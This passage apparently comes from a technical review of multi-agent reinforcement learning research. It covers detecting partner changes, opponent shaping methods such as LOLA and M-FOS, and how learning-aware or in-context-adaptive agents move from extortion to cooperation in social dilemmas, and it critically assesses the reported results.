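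No agent sees the whole team's history during play, so each one has a second network that learns to produce a matching vector from its own observations. The agent uses this vector to choose its actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested Fastap in four environments: a foraging game in which agents must reach food together, a predator-prey chase, a navigation task with landmarks, and a StarCraft battle of 10 allies against 14 enemies. In all four, the agents did worse with changing partners. The table gives average scores in the foraging game. QMIX is a standard method for training teams and has no special means of recognising partners. LIAM learns to predict partners' behaviour. ODITS was designed for partners that change between episodes, and ESCP was designed for sudden changes in a single agent's environment.

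| Method | Fixed partners | Change every 5–8 steps | Change every 6–7 steps | Change every 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastap | 0.642 | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.384 |
| Fastap without clustering | 0.594 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.246 |
| ODITS | 0.637 | 0.352 | 0.487 | 0.342 |
| LIAM | 0.597 | 0.415 | 0.454 | 0.362 |
| ESCP | 0.618 | 0.404 | 0.556 | 0.271 |
| QMIX | 0.569 | 0.306 | 0.444 | 0.222 |

ODITS and Fastap scored almost the same with fixed partners. But when partners changed every 5 to 8 steps, ODITS lost 45% of its score and QMIX lost 46%, while Fastap lost 12%.

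Fastap's lead is less secure than it looks, though. QMIX scored much higher when changes came every 6 to 7 steps than when they came every 5 to 8, even though the average frequency was the same. ESCP came within 0.011 of Fastap in the 6-to-7-step test, where the standard deviations were 0.22 for QMIX and 0.13 for ESCP. When the interval varied from 2 to 9 steps, ESCP scored slightly higher than Fastap (0.514 against 0.484), again with very large variation.

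Zhang and colleagues state that partners never changed within a training episode, but they later describe changes every 5 to 8 steps as the training condition. It is therefore also unclear whether Fastap coped with a kind of event it had never met or one it had trained on.

### Unfamiliar partners and unnoticed changes

An agent that does badly after a swap may have failed to notice the swap, or it may be bad at working with the new partner. A control run in which the agent plays with the new partner from the start helps distinguish between these explanations.

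Suppose a specialist trained with partner B makes ten soups in the second half of an episode. The agent under test makes six if B has been its partner throughout, and five if B replaced partner A halfway through. Unfamiliarity with B then explains four of the five missing soups, and the swap explains one. The swap may have lost that soup because A left the kitchen in a poor state, rather than because the agent failed to notice the change. If the agent still makes only five soups when the experimenter clears its memory at the moment of the swap, its memory of A did not cause the loss.

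In the Fastap study, QMIX scored 0.569 with fixed partners and 0.306 with partners that changed during an episode. The first score suggests that QMIX could work with unfamiliar partners, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the drop. But the comparison included no agent that was told of each change, and some of the loss may have been unavoidable, as when a partner abandons food that the others have almost reached.

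*Rotating policy training* addresses only unfamiliarity with partners. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained drones and observers to track targets together. At the start of each training episode, they drew each agent's policy from a pool of three, each trained with a different learning algorithm. They then tested the agents with a partner trained by a fourth algorithm. The rotated agents averaged 174.5 (standard deviation 180.3), and agents trained by independent PPO without rotation averaged 129.4 (standard deviation 153.7). The difference was not statistically significant.

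The agents trained without rotation had averaged 125.1 with their usual partners, so an unfamiliar partner did not measurably worsen their performance. Rotation also took three times as much training. Since no partner changed during an episode, the experiment does not show whether rotation helps an agent notice a change.

A later kitchen experiment isolates the failure to notice. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent for Overcooked that sorts recorded play into K clusters and trains one policy to respond to all of them. During a game it gives each cluster a weight w, which rises or falls according to how well the cluster predicts the partner's actions. After each update it applies a rule called *fixed share*:

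w ← (1 − α)w + α/K

This stops any weight from falling close to zero, much as an assumed chance of switching does for a Bayesian belief. The researchers compared TALENTS with a static version that left out this step, and swapped the partner at step 1,200, halfway through the episode. Both versions had the same trained policy, so they were equally able to work with the new partner once they had recognised it. The static version never updated its belief and earned less in the second half. An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), describes the static version's bias towards the first partner as "irrecoverably strong". The 100-round example would lead us to expect this, since outweighing 1,200 steps of evidence may take another 1,200.

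TALENTS also had a weakness that better detection could not fix. In a kitchen with a strict division of labour, it averaged 57 points with unfamiliar partners that never changed, while a simpler agent trained with the same population averaged 79. The researchers suspect that TALENTS had trained with too many ineffective partners to learn that kitchen well.

Two other studies show how to design such tests. *CooT* (2025) swapped partners between episodes and counted the episodes its agent needed to match its score with the new partner when there was no swap, a baseline that already allows for unfamiliarity. The agent took 3.67 episodes on average and never more than six, which is quick for a partner that stays but far too slow for a change within an episode. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) used replacements with opposite strengths, such as replacing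 a partner quick at the first task with one quick at the second. Otherwise, the old response may suit the new partner, and an agent that had not detected the swap would appear to have adapted.

### Robot arms in a shared workspace

Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, studied a case where responding late to a partner's change in behaviour could cause a collision. They simulated two robot arms sharing a 60 by 40 centimetre workspace. One arm moved objects while the other helped, competed for the object, blocked the way or stayed mostly still. The second arm changed its behaviour once, between steps 30 and 100 of a 200-step episode.

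The detector, UA-ToM, adds a small module to an existing robot-control model without changing that model. The module keeps a running belief about the other arm and compares the arm's predicted movements with its actual ones. In the step after a change, the prediction error rose to 2.3 times its usual level. Removing the prediction-error signal cut the detection score from 0.558 to 0.121. In Overcooked, the module's attention to recent observations mattered more, and removing it increased the delay from 13 steps to 26.

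The table includes only collisions that happened after the change. A collision means that the tips of the arms came within 10 centimetres of each other. Mamba is a general-purpose sequence model.

| Method | Detected within 3 steps | Collisions, 200-step episodes | Collisions, 300-step episodes | Steps closer than 15 cm, 300-step episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM | 86% | 1.01 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
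| Mamba | 85% | 1.11 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| LIAM | 62% | 0.99 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Told of the change | – | 1.07 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| No detection | – | 2.34 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

Naik and colleagues emphasise the 200-step result, in which detection roughly halved collisions. Detecting a change a few steps sooner made little difference in that setting. GRU, an older recurrent network, detected only 33% of changes within three steps but had 1.15 collisions, about as many as the other detectors.

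The results from the longer episodes undermine the case for detecting partner changes. The robot without detection had about as few collisions as the robot using UA-ToM and spent about as little time at close range. The robot using LIAM eventually detected 97% of the changes, but it spent nearly three times as long at close range as the robot that detected none.

The reported detection delays are hard to reconcile. UA-ToM's median delay was 2 steps, but its mean was 9.9. The robot with no detection scored 86.2 on the same measure, so UA-ToM's mean would be this far above its median if it missed about one change in ten. But Naik and colleagues also report that every method detected every change within five steps, which cannot be true of the same runs because a quarter of GRU's detections took six steps or more. All the partners were scripted, and the study included no people.

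### Partners that alternate between cooperation and defection

In a mixed-motive game, an agent that misses a change in its partner's policy may be exploited by a partner that has started to defect, or keep punishing one that has started to cooperate. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* tested this in two games where cooperation is a matter of degree. In the Apple-Pear game, each player earns 1 for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other's, and cooperating means leaving the other's fruit alone. In Fruit Gathering, both players collect apples, and a defector often fires a beam that removes the other player for 20 frames after two hits.

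Researchers trained one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then mixed them in proportions w and 1 − w to get any degree of cooperation between the two. A recurrent network estimated the partner's w from recent play, and the agent set its own w slightly higher. This works like a slightly more generous version of tit-for-tat.

The partner switched between full cooperation and full defection every 110 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 300 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair together earned more than if the agent had always defected. The partner switched between episodes in Apple-Pear, and may also have done so in Fruit Gathering, because training episodes there lasted at most 100 steps.

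The settings for Fruit Gathering help to explain why the agent's accuracy fell as the partner switched more often. At each step, the agent moved its estimate only 2% of the way towards the network's latest reading. Even if every reading were correct from the moment of the change, the estimate would take 34 steps to move halfway and 114 to move 90%. The readings also lag, because they are based on the last 50 states. The agent therefore has time to catch up with a partner that changes every 300 steps, but not with one that changes every 100, the fastest rate in the study.

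The test also doesn't show whether adapting benefited the agent. The partner followed its timetable regardless of what the agent did, and in both games a player earned more by cooperating less, however much the other player cooperated. The agent would therefore have earned the most by always defecting. A stronger test would use a partner whose level of cooperation depends on how the agent has treated it.

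Few newer studies test partner swaps in social dilemmas. Most later studies of partner changes within an episode use tasks with a shared reward, such as cooking and foraging, where an agent that misjudges its partner wastes effort but gives the partner no reason to retaliate.

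## Anticipating how a partner will learn

The methods described so far respond to a partner's change after it has begun. If the partner changes because it is learning, an agent may be able to predict the change, or even steer it, since the partner learns partly from what the agent does. Game theorists first asked whether two players can learn to predict each other.

### Mutual prediction

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, give a condition under which players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other. Each player knows its own payoffs, holds beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever maximises its expected payoff. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history, so a partner that learns or switches still has a single strategy. If each player's beliefs give some weight to the other's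 true strategy, however little, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The probability an agent initially gives its partner's true strategy also limits its total prediction error. If that probability is w, the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the partner's true behaviour and the agent's predictions add up to at most ln(1/w) on average, however long the game lasts. For w = 1/1000, the limit is 6.9. Predicting 90% cooperation from a partner that cooperates 60% of the time adds 0.311 a round, so the agent can make an error of that size in only about 22 rounds on average.

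However, the predictions only need to be right about what actually happens in the game. Two players who always defect may predict each other perfectly and never learn whether the other would have reciprocated cooperation. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation.

It is also hard to assign positive probability to a partner's actual strategy when the partner is reasoning in the same way. Suppose two patient players each think the other is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. Each player's best plan is to defect at once and see whether the other retaliates, because it could exploit an unconditional cooperator for the rest of the game. Both players therefore open with defection, which each had given zero probability because the two strategies it considered possible open with cooperation. Adding this testing strategy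 to their lists would change the best plan again.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that this problem arises in many repeated games. If the players' beliefs in such a game are diverse in a sense he calls neutral, each optimising player will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not play. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem remains true, but these players do not meet its condition.

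In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young prove that in some games, perfectly rational players who do not know each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When one player acts on a prediction, the other learns something from that action and may then behave differently, making the prediction wrong. Foster and Young's examples resemble matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each has a reason to be unpredictable.

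Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies to Nachbar that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

### LOLA

Researchers in reinforcement learning simplified the problem by assuming that the partner follows a particular learning rule. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, in which an agent evaluates its policy against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step.

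Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the agent's and the partner's policies, and V¹ and V² their expected rewards. A *naive learner* changes θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent increases

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), with Δθ² = η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ², which points in the direction that increases V² fastest, and η is the partner's assumed learning rate. For a small step, this objective is approximately V¹ + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂V¹. LOLA then changes θ¹ by

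δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

where δ is the agent's own learning rate. The first term is the naive learner's step. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how the agent would benefit from changes in the partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how the agent's policy affects what the partner learns.

A small example shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The partner cooperates with probability q. The agent cooperates with probability c after the partner has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected. Over a long game the average payoffs are

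V¹ = 2q − [cq + d(1 − q)]

V² = 2[cq + d(1 − q)] − q

The slope of V² with respect to q is 2(c − d) − 1. The partner therefore learns to cooperate more only if c exceeds d by more than 1/2.

A naive learner would lower both c and d, because it treats q as fixed, and cooperating then only lowers its payoff. LOLA's extra term adds 2η(2 − c + d) to the slope for c and subtracts the same amount from the slope for d. If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and η is 1, the slope for c changes from −0.5 to 3.5, and the slope for d from −0.5 to −4.5. The agent therefore moves towards c = 1 and d = 0, which is tit-for-tat.

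Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. They also tried different pairings:

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
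| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A naive learner gains from having a LOLA partner, but the LOLA agent gains more. These agents could compute exact gradients from both players' parameters and payoffs. When they had to estimate the gradients from play, the share of tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

### Three later routes

LOLA predicts a single step of the partner's learning and ignores the agent's own later learning. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) considers a chain of updates by both players. Its algorithm, Meta-MAPG, looks for a starting policy that will do well over the whole chain. The gradient has three terms, which account for the starting policy's effect on current play, on the agent's own later policies and on the partner's later policies. An older method, Meta-PG,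 lacks the third term, so it treats the partner's learning as something the agent can't influence.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Meta-MAPG earned a total of 13.8 over the chain, compared with 6.1 for Meta-PG. Removing either learning term from Meta-MAPG made it perform much worse. But the agent cooperated at first and then took advantage of its partner's attempts to cooperate, so it did not learn to be a reliable partner. In a task where two agents controlled the front and back legs of one simulated robot, the partner-learning term made little difference. Both agents received the same reward, so the partner was already learning to do what helped the agent.

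Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, did without the partner's parameters. Their method, LILI, summarises the partner's strategy in episode i as a short vector zⁱ. The vector stays fixed during the episode and then changes according to

zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ)

where τⁱ is the agent's record of the episode. One network predicts the next vector from the last episode, and a second uses that vector to predict the states and rewards of the next episode. The agent can therefore train both networks without ever observing the partner's strategy. It chooses actions to maximise its reward over many episodes, which gives it a reason to influence the partner's next strategy.

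In a test with two robot arms playing air hockey, LILI controlled the blocker. The striker always aimed away from the place where the blocker had last stopped the puck. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, while an ordinary reinforcement learner blocked 44%. The blocker also received a bonus for stopping shots on the left. A version of LILI that predicted the striker's behavior but ignored its own influence faced equal numbers of shots to the left, middle and right. The full version drew 41% of shots to the left by getting the striker to alternate between left and middle.

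The full version of LILI was too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and missed when their shots were imperfect. The version without influence blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert, while the ordinary learner blocked 18. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) extends LILI by also rewarding the agent for keeping the partner's strategy stable.

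*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats shaping a learner as a separate game. Each move in this game is a choice of policy for the next episode, and the reward is what that episode yields. The partner learns between episodes. The algorithm, M-FOS, maximises the total reward over many such updates by trial and error, so it does not need to differentiate through the partner's learning rule. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma against every learner it met than it would have through mutual cooperation. It did so through extortion, in which cooperation is the partner's best reply but the extorter takes the larger share. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other instead learn to reciprocate.

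### Why learning-aware agents cooperate

It is not obvious why agents that exploit naive learners should cooperate with each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains this cooperation by separating two pressures on such an agent. The paper uses the same relative payoffs as the example above, so that example can illustrate both pressures.

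Against a naive learner, tit-for-tat is more generous than necessary. An agent with c = 0.6 and d = 0 still makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner, though the partner learns more slowly. Once the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 1.4 a round and the partner 0.2, whereas both would earn 1 under tit-for-tat. An agent that benefits from many of the partner's updates therefore has reason to extort. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting learned to extort when trained against naive learners.

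But if two such extorters meet, neither changes its policy quickly enough for the other to shape it, so each can only learn a better reply to the other's current policy. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises it by an average of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in the next round, so both learn to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion turned into cooperation in this way.

Agents that met only other learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. They never saw a partner learn within the period over which they judged their policies, so they had no chance to learn that reciprocity could change a partner's behaviour. In mixed groups, playing against naive learners moved them from defection towards extortion, and playing against other learning-aware agents moved them from extortion towards cooperation. Agents that started as defectors escaped defection in these groups. Neural-network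 agents that read the actions of 20 successive ten-round games also escaped it when three quarters of their partners were naive. They had to infer from the record of play which kind of partner they had.

The same explanation applies to LOLA. A LOLA agent models a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, this modeled learner still resembles the other agent, and both pressures are present. If it looks 20 steps ahead, only the pressure to extort remains. Pairs of LOLA agents got low rewards with 20 steps because each was trying to extort the other. Adding back the naive gradient, which treats the partner's policy as fixed, improved their results.

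Whether agents find this cooperation by trial and error depends on how their algorithm weights current rewards against later ones. The naive partners in the neural-network experiment learned from 16 parallel games, so a single action had only a small effect on what they learned. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm, COALA-PG, corrects for this. Compared with COALA-PG, the M-FOS rule gives the current episode 16 times as much weight relative to later ones, and agents trained with it ended up defecting.

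COALA-PG was also tested in CleanUp-lite, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river and each player can temporarily freeze the other. Two COALA-PG agents that had trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods, and froze each other less often. A COALA-PG agent trained only with naive learners got them to do most of the cleaning, though the naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. The cooperation is therefore limited to partners who can resist being shaped.

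### Teaching a learner without predicting it

An agent may not have to predict how its partner learns in order to teach it to cooperate. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, present an agent that learns from its own reward alone and estimates its partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's place. If Q(s, a, b) is the value to the agent of its own action a and the partner's action b, the cooperative version of the agent maximises

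Q(s, a, b) + αQ(s, b̂, a)

where b̂ is its prediction of how the partner will respond to a. The second term swaps the two players' positions. A defecting version subtracts this term instead of adding it.

For instance, in one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and α set to 1, an agent that expects cooperation scores 3 + 3 = 6 by cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 by defecting. If it expects defection, cooperating still scores more, with 0 + 4 = 4 against 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative version is therefore easy to exploit. Against a PPO learner, it earned 0.7 a round and the learner earned 3.7.

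Morri and colleagues have the agent switch between the two versions. The agent keeps a CUSUM score of how much worse the partner's actions are for it than a cooperative partner's would be. When the score passes a threshold, it defects for K rounds and then returns to cooperation. A partner that can defect m times before the punishment starts gains m points but then loses 2K, so defecting leaves it worse off if K is greater than m/2.

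They trained both versions in advance, froze them and paired the combined agent with a PPO learner. They also tried an agent that learned both versions while it played. The games included the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gains 2 and the other loses 2. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round:

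| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with frozen agent | PPO with learning agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The frozen agent follows a fixed rule, so the learner faces a nearly ordinary single-agent problem in which cooperation yields the highest reward. The result with the learning agent is more surprising, because both players were changing throughout.

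The method worked less well in CleanUp-lite, where cooperation requires the players to divide tasks. The switching agent and a PPO learner earned a total of 16, compared with 14 for two PPO learners and 18 when the agent always used its cooperative version. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. All the teaching tests used PPO learners, so they do not show whether the agent could teach a partner that learns in another way.

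### Wrong assumptions about the learner

One objection to LOLA is that an agent rarely knows its partner's learning rule. Even assuming the wrong learning rate can change how the agent behaves. In the example with c and d, an agent that assumes η = 1 keeps moving towards tit-for-tat. An agent that assumes η = 0.25 starts to lower c again once the partner nearly always cooperates, because it then expects to gain less from shaping the partner than it loses by cooperating.

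Foerster and colleagues estimated the partner's parameters from its actions. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a player gains a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately.

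M-FOS and COALA-PG discover how partners learn by practising with them, but both methods rely on future partners learning much as the practice partners did. Results from Meta-MAPG, which also trains this way, provide some evidence of how much that matters. Its total reward fell from 13.8 to 11.1 with partners whose starting policies differed from those in training, although it still beat Meta-PG.

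Two LOLA agents also make inconsistent assumptions, since each treats the other as a naive learner. This is a practical form of Nachbar's problem, in which each player rules out what the other is doing. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping. As a result, LOLA agents may move away from a stable outcome they have already reached.

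If an agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA, the inconsistency only moves up a level. When Foerster and colleagues paired such a second-order agent with an ordinary LOLA agent, the two agents earned −1.17 and −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents earned. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. Another method, stable opponent shaping, mixes LOLA with a variant that *LOQA* (2024) describes as having strong convergence guarantees. Meulemans and colleagues' analysis suggests the inconsistency does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma if the agents look only a few steps ahead.

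Sudden switches are harder to deal with. LOLA's approximation assumes that the partner's next learning step is small, but a partner following a plan to defect in round 50 takes no learning steps. LILI can handle abrupt changes only between episodes, and only if they follow a pattern it has already seen. Morri and colleagues' agent detects switches rather than predicting them. Its CUSUM score rises once the partner starts defecting, whatever the reason, so the agent can respond to changes that no model of gradual learning would predict, but only after losing some reward.

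## Adapting to a co-player from the history of the episode

An agent can also learn to adapt by practising with many different partners. If it meets a new, unidentified partner in each episode, it has to work out from recent play whom it is facing. Training can then produce *in-context adaptation*, in which the network changes its behaviour according to the history it receives while its weights stay the same. The designer does not supply a list of strategies, as they would for Bayesian policy reuse, or a learning rule, as they would for LOLA.

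Suppose half the partners in training cooperate 90% of the time and half cooperate 10% of the time, and a network has to predict each partner's next action. Without memory, its best prediction is a 0.5 probability of cooperation in every round. If it can read the history, its best prediction rises to 0.82 after one cooperation and 0.89 after two. Bayes' rule gives these same predictions, although nobody programmed the rule into the network. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a network approaches Bayesian prediction if it is flexible enough and training succeeds, because Bayesian prediction has the lowest average error on the training mix.

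*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formulation of adaptation to changing opponents. They treated each version of an opponent as a separate task, and trained a starting policy and step sizes so that a few learning steps on games against one version would produce a good policy against the next. Their method changes the agent's weights during play.

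"Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments" tests a meta-learning method on simulated sumo wrestling between multi-legged robots. The opponent improved every round as if it were learning from 90 episodes of self-play, while the agent had only three episodes per round to adapt. In most cases the agent's win rate rose within about 100 episodes, while agents using other methods often got worse. With more than 50 episodes per round, ordinary continued training could also keep up. One of the other methods, RL², adapts only through a recurrent network's memory, which was cleared whenever the opponent changed, so RL² never had to detect a change. The games were also purely competitive, so they did not test adaptation to a cooperative partner.

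### Cooperation in a mixed pool

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that in-context adaptation can lead selfish agents to cooperate. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as the earlier LOLA example, where a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2.

Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed player. A fixed player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents received no labels identifying which kind of partner they had.

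Few such players make cooperation worthwhile. A simpler player, for example, might respond only to the agent's last action, cooperating with probability c after cooperation and d after defection. As in the LOLA example, the agent gains by cooperating with it only if c exceeds d by more than 1/2, which happens one time in eight if c and d are random. An agent in the pool therefore does best by quickly learning how its partner responds and then defecting against most fixed players.

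Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method that treats the partner as part of the environment. Their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict observations, rewards and the agent's own actions. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q̂ of each action. It then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

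p(a | history) · exp(βQ̂(history, a))

where p is the network's prediction of what the agent would do. The researchers retrained the network on the resulting games and repeated the cycle for 30 phases. With their setting of β = 0.01, an advantage of 10 points raises an action's probability only from 50% to 52.5%, so the policy changes gradually.

With both algorithms, and ten random seeds, learners in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection in two *ablations*, which are tests that remove one part of the set-up:

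- **Partner identified:** the agent received a fixed player's five probabilities at the start of the episode, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learner.
- **No fixed players:** the agent trained only against another learner.

The first ablation kept the same mix of partners, so meeting varied partners was not enough to produce cooperation. The agents also had to infer who their partners were. An agent that knows it is facing a learner can keep a separate policy for learners, and that policy does not need to adapt. The second ablation is harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced its initial training data, which came from games between fixed players, with random actions. A2C used no such data and still ended up defecting.

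### From best response to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation as a chain of three effects, and they tested each separately.

1. **Varied partners produce in-context best response.** They trained a PPI agent against fixed players only. When they then paired it with particular strategies, it found the best response to each within an episode.
2. **An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion.** They froze the first agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to draw the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the reward.
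3. **Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** They trained two of the extorters against each other. Each got the other to cooperate more as an episode went on, and the weight updates then reinforced this cooperation.

In the earlier account by Meulemans and colleagues, extortion worked on naive learners that updated their weights. Here, the same agent can be extorted because it adapts quickly within an episode, and also learns to extort through its slower weight updates.

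The second step worked with both algorithms, but only the A2C extorter earned more than the 1 a round it would have earned from mutual cooperation. It earned about 1.25 a round, while the PPI extorter earned about 0.9. The A2C agent's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had learned a complex strategy tailored to its frozen partner.

The third step is the least secure, because pairs of A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation but fell back into defection in some of the five runs. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The absence of fixed players may also have contributed. In the mixed pool, the presence of fixed players means that extorters have to work out whom they are facing. Without that need, they could have lost the readiness to adapt that extortion depends on.

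Partway through training in the mixed pool, both kinds of agent tried to extort other learners early in an episode and cooperated more later. This supports the proposed causal chain but does not show that it was the only cause of cooperation.

The experiment covered only a game with two players and two actions. In a larger group, a defection meant to punish one player may hurt all the others, which could make it harder to shape a particular partner. Weis and colleagues considered the fixed length of 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to play as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent that counted rounds could learn to defect near the end.

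### A switch in the middle of an episode

Every fixed player in the pool kept the same five probabilities for all 100 rounds. The learners changed their behaviour within an episode in response to their partner's play, but their weights stayed the same. The agents therefore never practised with a partner that abruptly adopts a new policy.

If a partner never changes, old observations are as useful as new ones. Suppose a fixed partner has cooperated k times in the n rounds that followed mutual cooperation. Since its probability of cooperating in such rounds was drawn uniformly, the best estimate of that probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 36 cooperations in 40 such rounds, the estimate is 0.88. If the true probability then drops to 0.3, the partner will typically cooperate in six of the next 20 such rounds, and the estimate will still be 43/62, or 0.69, so an agent that had learned its training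 task perfectly would adapt this slowly.

Other switches would be easier to handle. If a tit-for-tat partner starts defecting constantly after a long run of mutual cooperation, the players reach outcomes they have rarely seen, such as mutual defection. The agent has little earlier evidence about how the partner acts after those outcomes, so it can learn quickly. Weis and colleagues did not test either kind of switch.

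*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* provides the most direct test of in-context adaptation to a change of partner mid-episode. In the cooperative kitchen game Overcooked, a recurrent network could tell its partner whether to prepare ingredients or serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they did each job. In half the training episodes, a new partner took over at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test, a partner quick at serving replaced one quick at preparing ingredients after 300 of 600 steps. In all three kitchens, soup production recovered without any change to the network's weights or reset of its memory. The network also shifted its partner's work from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving soup.

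This shows that a network trained with partner swaps can adapt to one within an episode. The test included no agent trained without swaps, so we can't tell whether that training was necessary. The new partner differed from the old one only in speed and followed the agent's instructions, so it couldn't exploit the agent or retaliate.

### What training with switches should change

An agent that trains with partners that switch policies should learn to give recent evidence more weight. Genewein and colleagues tested whether networks can do this when predicting sequences of 256 zeros and ones, in which the probability of a one changed at hidden points. Recurrent networks and transformers predicted almost as well as possible, which required allowing for the chance that the probability had just changed.

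The networks also learned when changes tended to happen. They predicted the timing perfectly when changes came at regular intervals in training, but good predictions weren't guaranteed if the test used a different pattern from training. The Overcooked agent may have a similar weakness. Its training never included a swap in the first 30% of an episode or more than one swap per episode, so it may have learned to act as if neither happens. A test with one swap at the halfway point can't detect this.

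Designers can instead build an agent that allows for policy switches, as TALENTS does with its fixed-share rule. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) presents a single-agent method that estimates when the current conditions began and bases its belief about them only on data collected since then.

Training with switches could also weaken the incentive to cooperate. In the game Weis and colleagues used, an agent cooperates at a cost of 1 because its partner may repay it in the next round. If a new partner with no memory of the last round takes over first with probability s, the expected repayment is 2(1 − s)(c − d). With tit-for-tat, this exceeds the cost as long as s is below 1/2. With an extorter that has c = 0.6 and d = 0, s must be below 1/6. Occasional replacement should therefore leave fair reciprocity worthwhile, but it could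 remove the incentive to give in to an extorter, which was part of what led these agents to cooperate.

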